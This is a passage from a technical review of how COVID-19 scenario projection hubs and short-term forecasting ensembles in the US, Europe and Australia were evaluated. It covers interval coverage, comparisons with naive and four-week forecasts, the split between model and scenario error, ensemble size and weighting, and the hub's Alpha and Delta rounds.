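The abstract of the published evaluation describes the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels" but gives no figure. The preprint, *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), reported that coverage was near target for the most plausible scenarios and gave 79% as an example.

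Even in the scenarios and weeks that best matched reality, the 95% intervals covered only 79% of observations. About 21 in 100 observations fell outside the intervals, roughly four times the expected 5. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of the interval would have expected demand to exceed that level one time in 40. If the misses were split evenly between high and low, demand would have exceeded it about one time in ten.

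The evaluation contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. When a national wave is larger than projected, outcomes in dozens of states can fall outside their intervals in the same week, and several rounds covered the same months. One badly missed wave can therefore lower the pooled coverage a great deal. The 79% coverage fairly describes the hub's record in 2021 and 2022, but it is a weak guide to its coverage over many pandemics.

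### Comparison with simpler methods

The ensemble could outperform its member models and still do worse than a simple rule, so comparing it with them could not show whether it was worth the effort. Weather forecasters can compare a forecast with the average for the time of year, but in February 2021 the United States had never had a February with widespread COVID-19. Howerton and colleagues therefore used three other comparators.

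The naive model assumed that the latest level would continue for the whole projection period, with a spread based on past variation. It repeated the Forecast Hub's baseline for the first week in every later week. The ensemble's WIS was 46% better than the naive model's for cases, 39% better for hospital admissions and 58% better for deaths. But the results varied greatly by round. In its worst round for cases, the ensemble's score was more than three times as bad as the naive model's.

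The trend-continuation model fitted a smooth curve to the past year of data in each place and extended it. The ensemble consistently beat this model too.

The four-week forecasts were a much stronger comparator. For each week, Howerton and colleagues used the prediction the Forecast Hub's ensemble had made four weeks earlier. The scenario ensemble's WIS was 48% worse than that of these forecasts for cases, 41% worse for admissions and 104% worse for deaths. Among rounds that no new variant had cut short, the scenario ensemble beat the forecasts for cases and admissions only in Rounds 11 and 12.

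This comparison favors the forecasts, because for all but the first few weeks of a round, the forecasters had newer data than the scenario teams did. A hospital planning in October for the following March could not wait for a forecast issued in February. In their replies to reviewers, Howerton and colleagues took the result as a sign that recent data matter. If so, the gap mostly reflects the accuracy lost by having to project early.

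In another way, the comparison favors the scenario hub. Forecasters had to put every possible future into one distribution, while the scenario hub submitted four distributions and had only the closest one or two scored. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could "tip the scales". They also note that the Forecast Hub's own team had flagged its four-week forecasts of cases and admissions as unreliable. The Forecast Hub predicted admissions by day, which raises a smaller problem. To get weekly figures, Howerton and colleagues sampled from each day's distribution and added the samples. If they drew the days independently, the weekly intervals would be too narrow, because a forecast that is too low on Monday will usually be too low on Tuesday.

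### Rising and falling trends

A projection can have the wrong level and still be useful if it shows that a wave is coming. Howerton and colleagues therefore classified each week in each place as increasing, flat or decreasing, based on the change from two weeks before. They set the thresholds so that a third of observations would count as flat. For hospital admissions, an increase meant a rise of more than 11% and a decrease meant a fall of more than 17%. They classified the ensemble's median the same way.

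The ensemble projected the right trend 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecasts. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and assuming the current trend would continue scored 34%. Because the scenario teams' data were much older, matching the forecasts is a better result than the WIS comparison would suggest.

But the ensemble did worst on the trend that matters most to hospitals:

| Observed trend | Share the ensemble identified | Share of its calls of this trend that were right |
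|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 44% | 48% |
| Flat | 57% | 39% |
| Increasing | 24% | 45% |

The ensemble correctly projected 24% of the increases, fewer than the third that random guessing would have. It missed so many because it rarely projected an increase. If increases made up a third of observations, the figures in the table imply that only about 18% of its projections were increases. When it did project one, it was right 45% of the time, which is better than chance. It projected a decrease in only 23% of observed increases and a flat line in the remaining 53%.

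Some of those flat lines came from how the hub combines models. The weekly median can stay level even when every model projects a wave, if they project it at different times. The ensemble's 95th percentile is less affected by this, and it correctly identified 46% of increases. But only 38% of the increases it projected were correct, and it identified fewer flat periods. An agency might still prefer the 95th percentile if it would rather prepare for a wave that never comes than miss a real one.

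The test penalizes errors in timing. A team that projected a wave of exactly the right size but three weeks too late would get several weeks wrong as the wave rose and several more as it fell. Howerton and colleagues say this happened to some extent with the Delta wave.

### Right for the wrong reason

Howerton and colleagues also tested their method of selecting plausible scenario-weeks. If the models were sound and the selected scenarios were the closest to reality, projections for the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored better than those for the other scenarios, and better than those that continued after a variant took over. They did in 24 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome.

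If each of the four scenarios had been equally likely to score best, a plausible scenario would have done so in about 16 of 42 cases, because half of the rounds had one plausible scenario and half had two. The observed 24 is higher, but not by enough to make the selection look reliable. Cutting the projections off when a variant took over worked better. In the seven affected rounds, it left the score the same or improved it in 64 of 84 combinations of scenario, round and outcome, although shorter projections tend to score better anyway.

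Choosing the scenario whose projections came closest to the observed data can hide errors, because errors in the models can offset those in an implausible scenario. For example, if the models tend to underestimate waves, they will look best in a scenario that is too pessimistic.

In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) merged all four scenarios instead of selecting the plausible ones afterwards, which they argued could depend on additional assumptions that are hard to see. For each quantile, they took the median of the four scenarios' values, then scored the result as if it were a forecast. Across ten rounds from Round 5 onward, they found the merged ensemble well calibrated overall and better than individual models merged in the same way.

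This method tests the hub's complete output, including the choice of scenarios, and prevents evaluators from selecting only the scenarios that did best. But it can hide how extreme the worst scenario is. Suppose the 95th percentiles for one week are 20,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 90,000 admissions. The merged value is 40,000, and it would still be 40,000 if the highest were 200,000. That makes sense if the scenarios are bounds and the truth should lie between them, which is the situation Bay and colleagues had in mind. It makes less sense if one axis is a decision, such as whether to vaccinate children, because only one of the two options will actually happen. And when the merged ensemble misses, the score alone does not show whether the scenarios or the models caused the error.

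### Splitting the error in two

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give a more exact account of how errors can cancel. Let M(x) be what a model projects under assumption x and T(x) what would really happen under x. The hub publishes M for its scenario value, s. The world then takes some other value, r, and everyone observes T(r). The difference between the two has two parts:

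```
M(s) − T(r)  =  [M(s) − T(s)]  +  [T(s) − T(r)]

visible      =  model           +  scenario
error           miscalibration     deviation
```

Model miscalibration is the error that would remain if the scenario had come true exactly. Scenario deviation is the difference that the wrong assumption makes to the real outcome. Because the two can have opposite signs, Howerton and Lessler also define a total error, which adds their sizes:

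```
total error = |M(s) − T(s)| + |T(s) − T(r)|
```

Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions at 70% vaccine coverage, but that coverage would in fact have led to 130,000. Coverage turns out to be 80%, and there are 100,000 admissions.

```
model miscalibration = 100,000 − 130,000 = −30,000
scenario deviation   = 130,000 − 100,000 = +30,000
visible error        = 100,000 − 100,000 = 0
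total error          =  30,000 +  30,000 = 60,000
```

The model was 30,000 admissions too low for the scenario its users had asked about, yet this projection would look perfect on a chart. The 2023 evaluation's method would also score it as perfect if 70% was the closest scenario.

The errors can also add up. If the model had projected 160,000 admissions at 70%, its miscalibration would have been +30,000 and the visible error 60,000. Scoring the plausible scenario would then have attributed all 60,000 to miscalibration, twice the true amount.

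Rerunning the model at the coverage that actually occurred doesn't fix this. If the model projects 90,000 admissions at 80% coverage, its error there is 10,000, which is a poor guide to its 30,000 error at 70%. The rerun also shows that the model underestimates the benefit of vaccination, which matters more for policy. It projects that ten more points of coverage prevent 10,000 admissions, when they really prevent 30,000. A second model that projected 100,000 admissions at 70% and 70,000 at 80% would be 30,000 too low in both cases but would get the benefit of vaccination exactly right. The second model is therefore better for a vaccine committee, even though it is less accurate at the coverage that occurred.

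Howerton and colleagues write in their 2023 evaluation that the contrast between scenarios is what matters when a hub is helping someone decide on an intervention, and that their scores do not assess it.

### Estimating what would have happened

The difficulty is that T(s) never happens. Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to deal with this.

The 2023 evaluation scored only the plausible scenarios. It treated a scenario's deviation from reality as zero if it was small enough, so no one had to estimate an unseen outcome. But nobody knows where the cutoff should be. A loose cutoff counts errors in the scenarios as errors in the models, while a strict one may leave nothing to score. The results also apply only to the scenarios that nearly came true.

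One approach is to model the errors. Actual vaccine coverage differs from state to state, so an analyst can rerun each model at each state's actual coverage, calculate its error there, and fit a curve relating error to coverage. The curve gives an estimate of the error at 70% coverage, even if no state had exactly that level. The main weakness is that teams have to rerun their models without using anything they have learned since, and they have an incentive to use it. Fitting each model's errors separately may also imply a different "true" outcome for each model.

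One approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. The analyst fits a curve relating actual admissions to actual coverage across the states, adjusts for other differences between them, and uses the curve to estimate what admissions would have been at 70% coverage. No model has to be rerun, and all of them are compared with the same estimate. Epidemiologists already have methods for such causal questions, and climate scientists have evaluated old temperature projections in a similar way. But the method works only if the curve is right, and the curve is harder to fit for weekly admissions, which the COVID-19 hub mostly projects, than for a season's total.

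Howerton and Lessler tested all three on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate T(s) exactly. They created 50 locations with basic reproduction numbers between 2 and 3 and vaccine coverage between 30% and 50%. Each projection model used the same kind of equations as the simulated truth but slightly wrong transmission values. The models projected the final outbreak size at 30% and 50% coverage. With ten models and two scenarios, there were 20 error distributions to recover.

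Scoring the plausible scenario gave biased results for both levels of coverage. Locations closest to the 30% scenario actually had coverage between 30% and 40%, so their outbreaks were smaller than they would have been at 30%, and the projections looked too high. Locations closest to the 50% scenario had the opposite bias. The same thing will happen whenever a hub's scenarios bracket the actual value, because that value is then above the lower scenario and below the higher one.

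The other two methods were more accurate. Howerton and Lessler found no significant difference between the estimated and true error distributions in 14 of 20 cases when they modeled the errors, and in 10 of 20 when they estimated the missing outcomes. These are modest results for a simulation with perfect data, because failing to find a difference is a fairly weak standard of success.

Modeling the errors worked better where transmission was high, because the reruns captured how herd immunity makes the relationship between coverage and outbreak size nonlinear. Estimating the missing outcomes worked well only when the analysis included each location's reproduction number. Howerton and Lessler supplied the exact numbers, but a real analyst would have to estimate them. The bias from estimating outcomes was the same for every model, however, so this method should still allow fair comparisons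 between models. Howerton and Lessler prefer it in most cases, suggest using both methods where possible, and would score plausible scenarios only as a last resort.

Either method would be difficult to apply to the hub's early rounds because both need an assumption whose actual value can be measured and differs between places. Vaccine coverage meets that condition, but the early rounds specified it nationally and left each team to divide it among the states, so the teams' state projections did not all use the same coverage assumption. A variant's transmissibility barely meets it, since every state faced the same Delta variant. For restrictions, Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to compare with the scenarios. Rerunning the old models with corrected assumptions might still work for some rounds, and the 2023 evaluation recommended it as a complementary test.

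Howerton and Lessler therefore advise hubs to write an evaluation plan while designing the scenarios. Among other things, the plan has to settle who is responsible for assumptions that do not vary. Suppose a hub tells every team to assume a vaccine is 90% effective, and it turns out to be 70% effective. An analyst could treat this as a scenario that did not come true or as part of the models' error. If the hub had left the number to the teams and they had all chosen 90%, the projections would have been identical, but the whole error would have been the models'. Deciding this in advance keeps a hub from picking whichever answer makes its record look better.

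Even a perfect estimate of model miscalibration would not explain its cause. A model with the wrong transmission rate can miss by the same amount as one that leaves out reinfection. Every projection model in the simulation had essentially the right structure, so Howerton and Lessler's results do not show how well their methods would work when a mechanism is missing. The 2023 evaluation did not separate wrong parameter values from missing mechanisms either. Howerton and colleagues chose not to compare the models' structures or parameters because teams had changed their models between rounds. Telling the two causes apart requires looking at the rounds individually.

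## What short-term forecasting hubs found about ensembles

A scenario hub has four to nine models per round and few scored rounds, so it gets little evidence on how best to combine its models. Forecasting hubs collect new predictions every week and can score them within about a month. By May 2022, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had gathered over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (2022). With that much data, researchers can test how many models an ensemble needs, whether mixing different kinds of model helps, and whether models with a good record should get more weight.

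### Deaths and cases

The Forecast Hub's ensemble predicted deaths well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best WIS, at 0.61 times that of a baseline that repeats the latest weekly figure, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of observations. Two individual models came close, at 0.63 and 0.64. The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its predictions, although it ranked first less often than any other.

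The ensemble tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of observations.

Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only seven models, including the hub's ensemble, beat the baseline at the state level. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon, including one week ahead.

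Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow reported cases by a few weeks. Cases have no equally reliable early indicator, so many forecasters in effect extended the recent trend. Lopez and colleagues found that teams most often projected an increase when cases were about to peak. The baseline, which always projects no change, still beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its prediction intervals were wider.

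### How many models an ensemble needs

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, tested how ensemble size affects performance. They used the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 dates between March 2021 and March 2022. For each country and outcome, they formed every combination of two or more models, except those whose models had too few forecasts in common. They combined the forecasts in each set by taking the median at each quantile, then compared the result's WIS with that of an ensemble of all available models.

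Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble size from two models to four. After that, scores usually leveled off or improved slowly, although forecasts of deaths in Poland kept improving for longer. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the baseline.

*Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result for US forecasts of influenza and COVID-19. Going from four to seven models improved the average score for influenza admissions by only 2%, but it narrowed the spread of scores between ensembles by 56.5%. The extra models therefore mainly reduce an organizer's risk of getting a poor ensemble from whichever teams volunteer. Part of that narrowing is automatic, because large ensembles drawn from one pool share most of their members. For example, any two sets of eight models from a pool of ten have at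 least six in common. But Becker and colleagues also saw the spread shrink among small ensembles, some of which had no members in common.

A standard formula explains why the gains level off. Suppose each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. If k models each give a single number, the error of their average has this variance:

```
variance = v × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ]
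```

When ρ is 0.5, the average of two models has 75% of the error variance of a single model, the average of four has 62.5%, and the average of eight has about 56%. Adding more models cannot reduce the variance below 50% because all the models share that part of the error. Medians of quantiles do not follow the formula exactly, but they have the same limit.

### Whether mixing kinds of model helps

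That formula suggests an organizer should look for models that make different errors, for example by mixing mechanistic and statistical ones. Becker and colleagues compared ensembles of a single type with ensembles that mixed mechanistic, semi-mechanistic and statistical models. The two had similar ranges of scores, and mixing gave no clear advantage. They also found no clear relationship between how far apart the models' predictions were and how well the ensemble performed.

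The result seems to conflict with a well-known identity for averages of single-number forecasts:

```
squared error of the average = average squared error of the models
                             − average squared distance from the average
```

If two models forecast 80 and 120 admissions and the outcome is 110, their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The forecasts average 100, and each is 20 away from that average, so the identity gives the average forecast a squared error of 500 − 400 = 100. More disagreement helps only if the models that add it are accurate enough. If the first model had forecast 60 instead of 80, the models would disagree more, but their average would fall to 90 and its squared error would rise to 400.

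Becker and colleagues' test compared few single-type ensembles, and its pool contained no near-identical or clearly poor models. The result therefore doesn't mean that four versions of one model would do as well as four independent ones.

Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, are more favorable to mixing mechanistic and statistical models, which they credit with substantially improving Australia's forecasts. But they compared their ensemble with its individual members, not with ensembles of one model type, so the European comparison is a more direct test of mixing.

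The best kind of model may also depend on how far ahead it forecasts. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, ran 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks. Mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones when the horizon increased from 7 to 14 days.

### Why past performance can mislead

Giving more weight to models with good recent scores seems an obvious improvement. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this for the US Forecast Hub. They selected the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and gave model m this weight:

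```
w_m = exp(−θ × relative WIS of m) / [ sum of the same term over all ten ]
```

When θ is zero, all the models get equal weight. A larger θ gives more weight to the models with better scores. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. They call an ensemble that uses past scores in this way "trained."

From May 2021 to March 2022, the trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median for deaths but did worse for cases. A few models had consistently forecast deaths well, so their past scores were informative, but the best model for cases kept changing.

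In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave was ending, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its performance dropped. Much the same happened with the JHUAPL-Bucky model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

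A small example shows why this happens. Suppose weekly cases go from 100,000 to 150,000 to 225,000 and then fall back to 150,000. One model always projects 50% growth, and another always projects no change. During the rise, the growth model is exactly right, and the flat model misses by 50,000 and then 75,000. An ensemble trained on those weeks would rely almost entirely on the growth model, which projects about 338,000 cases for the last week and misses by 188,000. A simple average of the two models would miss by 131,000. The scores used to train the ensemble were accurate, but they only measured how well each model projected cases during the rise.

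Ray and colleagues found that limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the trained case forecasts, mostly near peaks. The hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for cases and deaths. Many European teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with very few models.

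LNQ-ens1, an ensemble of three machine learning models, beat the hub's own ensemble on most measures, according to Lopez and colleagues. Its team set the weights by hand each week, based on the previous week's results. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the ensemble was not tested on Delta or Omicron, and its description is too short to tell whether the weights, the models or the data explain its performance.

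Influenza gave researchers several more seasons to study. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested six trained ensembles on US hospital admissions. Three used weighted medians and three used weighted means, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. These are their national WIS values divided by that of the untrained median, so a figure below 1 means that training helped:

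| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median, but no single one did so in all three. The trained ensemble that did best in 2024–25 had scored more than twice as badly as the untrained median two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues therefore prefer the untrained median for now. Training looks better in their state-level results, where both two-week versions beat the untrained median every season, by 2% to 13%. Even there, an organizer would have had to choose a two-week version in advance and wait for enough scores each season before using the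 weights.

Becker and colleagues found no consistent gain from selecting the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models that had performed best over the previous four weeks, with or without extra weighting. Fox and colleagues had more success by scoring whole combinations instead of individual models. The combination with the best past record beat a random one of the same size 88% of the time, while a set of the best individual models did so 63% of the time. But their best four-model combination only roughly matched the hub's full ensemble. Selection may therefore let a hub use fewer models without making its forecasts much better.

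Weights could instead depend on the current phase of the epidemic. Béchade and colleagues built an ensemble that adapts to the current rate of transmission. It beat all the others on their simulated outbreaks, but the plain median did best on real COVID-19 data.

### Australia's small ensemble

Australia's forecasting group was closer in size to a scenario hub than the US and European forecasting hubs were. Two to four teams contributed each week, and the group pooled equal shares of their simulated trajectories, an untrimmed linear opinion pool. Moss and colleagues evaluated about 100,000 of its daily case predictions, made between July 2020 and December 2022 for up to 28 days ahead.

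The ensemble ranked first or second for 67% of predictions on days with at least one case. When three teams contributed, the ensemble was one of four forecasts, so it would have ranked in the top two half the time by chance. Coverage was good in most periods and worst in the Omicron BA.1 wave of early 2022, when the forecasts were too low as cases surged, then too high, and put the peaks one to two weeks late. All four teams contributed for much of that wave, but the intervals from their pooled trajectories were still too narrow.

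Vaccines protected less well against Omicron, the share of infections that people reported had changed, and school holidays had reduced contact. Two teams with mechanistic models changed their assumptions about immunity and reporting, expecting lower and earlier projected peaks. But when they refitted the models to the cases reported so far, other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecasts hardly changed. In the four-group model, for instance, fitting can offset a smaller susceptible share by raising the transmission rate.

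New data helped more a few months later. On June 11, 2022, the group reported forecasts of falling cases in every state and territory, in line with the recent trend. Five days later it received genomic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster the BA.5 subvariant was spreading than its predecessors. The teams added this advantage to the mechanistic models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, although reported cases had not yet started to rise. They did so later that month and peaked in July.

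### How much warning variant nowcasts give

The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, which opened in October 2024, collects nowcasts, which are estimates of the present situation from incomplete data. The hub tracks variants by clade, a group of related viruses that share certain mutations. Each week, teams estimate the daily share of infections from each of up to nine clades, plus an "other" group, in every state. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the hub's first eight months.

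The estimates run from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it. They mostly cover the recent past because laboratories often publish a sequence weeks after collecting the sample. The hub lists a clade only after it reaches 1% of US sequences in at least one of the last three complete weeks, so teams are not asked to predict new clades.

Most of the models assume that a growing variant's odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, rise by a constant percentage each day:

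```
p(t) / [1 − p(t)]  =  p(0) / [1 − p(0)]  ×  exp(s t)
```

Here p is the variant's share and s is its daily growth advantage. If s is 0.1, a variant takes 46 days to go from 1% to 50%. If sequences arrive two weeks late, analysts who see it at 1% have about 32 days before it reaches 50%.

Forecasters had a similar amount of warning for clade 25A, which the hub added to its list on February 5, 2025, and which was dominant by the beginning of March. MacArthur and colleagues examined three states closely and found that models tended to do worst early in the clade's rise, when warning would have been most useful. Outside California, sequences available on February 19 suggested that the clade had jumped from under 25% to 50% in a week, but later data showed a much more gradual rise.

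The baseline, which pools sequences from the whole country and gives every state the same estimate, was also hard to beat. Outside California, no model's central estimates scored better, and the closest was practically tied. Two models built by California's health department did 1% to 2% better than the baseline in their own state, probably because the department had more sequences and received them sooner. California supplied 9,220 sequences over the period, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each. In states with so little data, a model that tries to capture local differences may mostly be fitting noise. MacArthur and colleagues report that the baseline has done worse in more recent nowcasts, so its advantage may not last.

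A variant's share alone does not show whether a wave is coming. In Australia, BA.5's share was rising while total cases were falling. Forecasting cases also requires a model of transmission. A growth advantage alone does not show whether the variant is more transmissible or better at escaping immunity, and the two can lead to very different epidemics several months later.

A few weeks' notice is too short for scenario designers to know which variant will matter over the next six months. But a hub can use it to warn users that a round is going out of date and to help choose assumptions for the next one.

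### What carries over to scenario hubs

The case for using an ensemble also applies to scenario projections. Like the forecasting ensembles, the scenario hub's ensemble ranked near the top more consistently than any individual model. Four models also look like a sensible minimum, with more teams making the result more dependable. That minimum is less certain for scenario projections, though, because it comes from forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and over six months models have more time to develop the same errors.

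Equal weights are an even safer choice for a scenario hub than for a forecasting hub. Forecasting hubs struggled to learn useful weights from weekly scores. A scenario hub has to wait months for the results of a full round, and by then a team may have changed its model. A scenario hub's scores also combine model errors with differences between the scenario and what actually happened, so a team could get extra weight because its model's errors happened to offset those differences.

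The finding about diversity does not apply to scenario projections. A model forecasting one or two weeks ahead can often leave out waning immunity without losing much accuracy, because few people lose protection in that time. Over a six-month round, the same omission can change the projected size of the next wave. Purely statistical models are also poorly suited to most scenarios, even if they forecast next week's admissions well.

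The forecasting hubs' preference for the median is also a poor guide for scenario hubs. Ray and colleagues favored it because software errors or odd data sometimes led teams to submit wildly wrong forecasts. In February 2021, after Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths, forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. A scenario hub has time to discuss outliers with the teams before releasing a round, and more reason to preserve real disagreement. Béchade and colleagues found that the more their models disagreed, relative to the size of the forecast, the larger the ensemble's error tended to be. Their forecasts covered only one or two weeks, but the result supports treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty instead of averaging it away.

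Scenario hubs will probably have the same difficulty with rising epidemics. Cramer and colleagues found that the two teams that regularly forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large at that horizon as at one week. Underprediction was the largest source of the increase. A scenario hub can specify a new variant or a change in policy, but that helps only if its organizers think to include it and the models can represent it.

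## Rounds 1 to 7: restrictions, vaccine uptake and the Delta wave

The hub's first seven rounds ran from December 2020 to July 2021, while the United States was rolling out vaccines, lifting most restrictions and facing two new variants. Round 1 left out Alpha and Rounds 2 to 5 left out Delta, so their scenarios did not match what happened. Rounds 6 and 7 are more instructive because their projections were badly wrong even though they included Delta with about the right transmissibility.

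The scenarios changed as health agencies' questions changed, as the timeline compiled by Runge and colleagues shows:

| Round | Data up to | What the scenarios varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 15, 2020 | Mixtures of distancing, masking, vaccine supply and hesitancy |
| 2 | January 23, 2021 | Restrictions and vaccine supply together; Alpha |
| 3 | March 6 | Vaccine supply; restrictions |
| 4 | March 27 | The same, with updated estimates |
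| 5 | May 1 | Vaccine uptake; restrictions |
| 6 | May 29 | Vaccine uptake; Delta's transmissibility |
| 7 | July 3 | The same, with updated estimates |

In the winter, vaccines were scarce, so the hub varied the supply of doses. By May, the limit was the number of people willing to be vaccinated. In Rounds 5 to 7, the hub therefore varied the level at which coverage would stop rising, basing it on surveys of vaccine hesitancy.

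Keeping to four scenarios limited what Round 2 could show. One of its axes combined distancing orders, mask rules and vaccine supply, which have eight combinations even with only two levels each. The hub kept only the combination with the most optimistic choice for all three and the one with the most pessimistic. The projections could therefore show the combined effect of the three factors, but not their separate effects.

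### How restrictions entered the models

*Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes the Round 4 scenarios. These specified a single quantity, adherence, which covered both official rules and how people behaved, rather than listing individual rules such as mask mandates or limits on gatherings. Each team estimated adherence for March 2021, then lowered it in a straight line from April until it was either 50% or 80% below the March level in September.

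In a compartmental model, this amounts to changing the transmission rate over time. A simple way to write it is:

```
β(t) = β0 × [1 − a(t)]
```

Here β0 is the transmission rate if nobody takes precautions, and a(t) is the share of transmission that precautions prevent at time t. The model needs only a schedule of values for a(t), with no new state or flow.

The same instruction could have very different effects in different models. Suppose one team estimates that precautions prevented 40% of transmission in March. Halving that to 20% raises β from 60% to 80% of β0, an increase of a third. If another team estimates 60%, halving it to 30% raises β from 40% to 70% of β0, an increase of 75%. Both teams have followed the specification and could fit the March data equally well, because case counts depend on β, not on how much transmission precautions prevented. For comparison, the hub assumed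 Alpha was 50% more transmissible than earlier viruses.

Howerton and colleagues later looked for data to check these assumptions and found none specific enough. Policy databases list the rules in force, and mobility data show how much people moved, but neither measures how much transmission those rules and habits prevented. Checking for a 50% fall from the March level also requires knowing that level, and each team had its own estimate. An analyst could infer the effect on transmission by fitting a model to later case counts, but the result would depend on that model's assumptions about immunity and variants, which are part of what is being tested.

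### The Alpha wave

The scenarios included the Alpha variant from Round 2 onward. The hub specified it only as a higher β, which any of the models could represent. The ensemble still projected the wave inaccurately. Howerton and colleagues found that the Round 3 projections missed the increases, while the Round 4 projections showed a wave that was too long and too large.

Round 3's data ended on March 6, after two months of rapidly falling cases. Round 4's data ended three weeks later, on March 27, when cases were rising in several states. The reversal suggests that the models relied heavily on the latest trend, as many short-term case forecasters did, although Howerton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

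In all four Round 4 scenarios, the ensemble projected that cases would rise through May and fall sharply by July, with deaths peaking at 7,000 to 11,100 a week. When CDC published the results on May 5, national cases, hospitalizations and deaths were already stable or falling, and April's figures had been at the low end of the projections.

The scenarios may also have contributed to the errors. Actual vaccine coverage lay between Round 4's two assumptions in only 3 of the 13 weeks before Delta took over, and nobody knows how adherence changed. Borchering and colleagues also report that new variants and relaxed precautions both contributed to the spring increase in all the models, but the size of each contribution differed between models. This difference affects the projections because Alpha could not increase transmission further once it had replaced the older viruses, whereas adherence would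 keep falling until September.

The models agreed more on how the scenarios compared. Their estimates of the benefit of keeping precautions in place varied widely, but every model projected its worst outcomes when low adherence was combined with slow vaccination.

Two of the six models in Round 4 had projected a late-summer surge in cases if vaccination was slow. Cases did surge then, but the cause was Delta, which Round 4 had left out, so the surge is not evidence that the two models' assumptions were right.

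### What the hub projected for Delta

Delta's share of US infections passed half on June 26, eight weeks after Round 5's data ended. A month earlier, in a May 26 briefing, the Virginia Department of Health (2021) had estimated population immunity at over 65% and projected that the state's overall case rate would fall.

The Round 6 scenarios made Delta either 20% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha. The choice mattered because it could determine whether cases fell or grew. If each person with Alpha infected 0.8 others, cases would fall. With a variant 20% more transmissible, that figure would be 0.96, and cases would still fall. At 40% it would be 1.12 and at 60% it would be 1.28, so cases would grow.

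In the 2021 preprint of *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, the ensemble projected that cases would keep falling in every state if Delta was 20% more transmissible. At 40%, it projected a fairly small wave peaking in early October, and at 60%, a larger one peaking in mid- to late September. Half of Round 6's scenarios therefore had no Delta wave.

Round 7 raised the lower assumption to 40%. Nine teams used data up to July 3 to project the 26 weeks to January 1, 2022. Vaccine coverage among people aged 12 and over leveled off at 70% or 80% by the end of the year:

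| | Delta 40% more transmissible than Alpha | Delta 60% more transmissible than Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| **80% coverage** | Most optimistic | High coverage, faster variant |
| **70% coverage** | Low coverage, slower variant | Most pessimistic |

The column with the more transmissible Delta also had lower vaccine effectiveness. Two doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine were 85% effective against symptoms, compared with 90% in the other column, and one dose was 35% effective, compared with 50%. The difference between the columns therefore reflects vaccine effectiveness as well as transmissibility.

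In the most pessimistic scenario, the ensemble's median projection was 7.6 million cases and 96,000 deaths over six months. Raising vaccination coverage to 80% reduced the projected totals by about 1.5 million cases and 21,000 deaths but did not prevent the wave.

### What followed

The wave came, and it was much larger than projected. Truelove and colleagues compare the national weekly peaks with the ensemble's medians for the two scenarios in which Delta was 60% more transmissible:

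| Weekly peak | Projected, 80% coverage | Projected, 70% coverage | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 349,000 | 414,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 46,000 | 56,000 | 87,000 |
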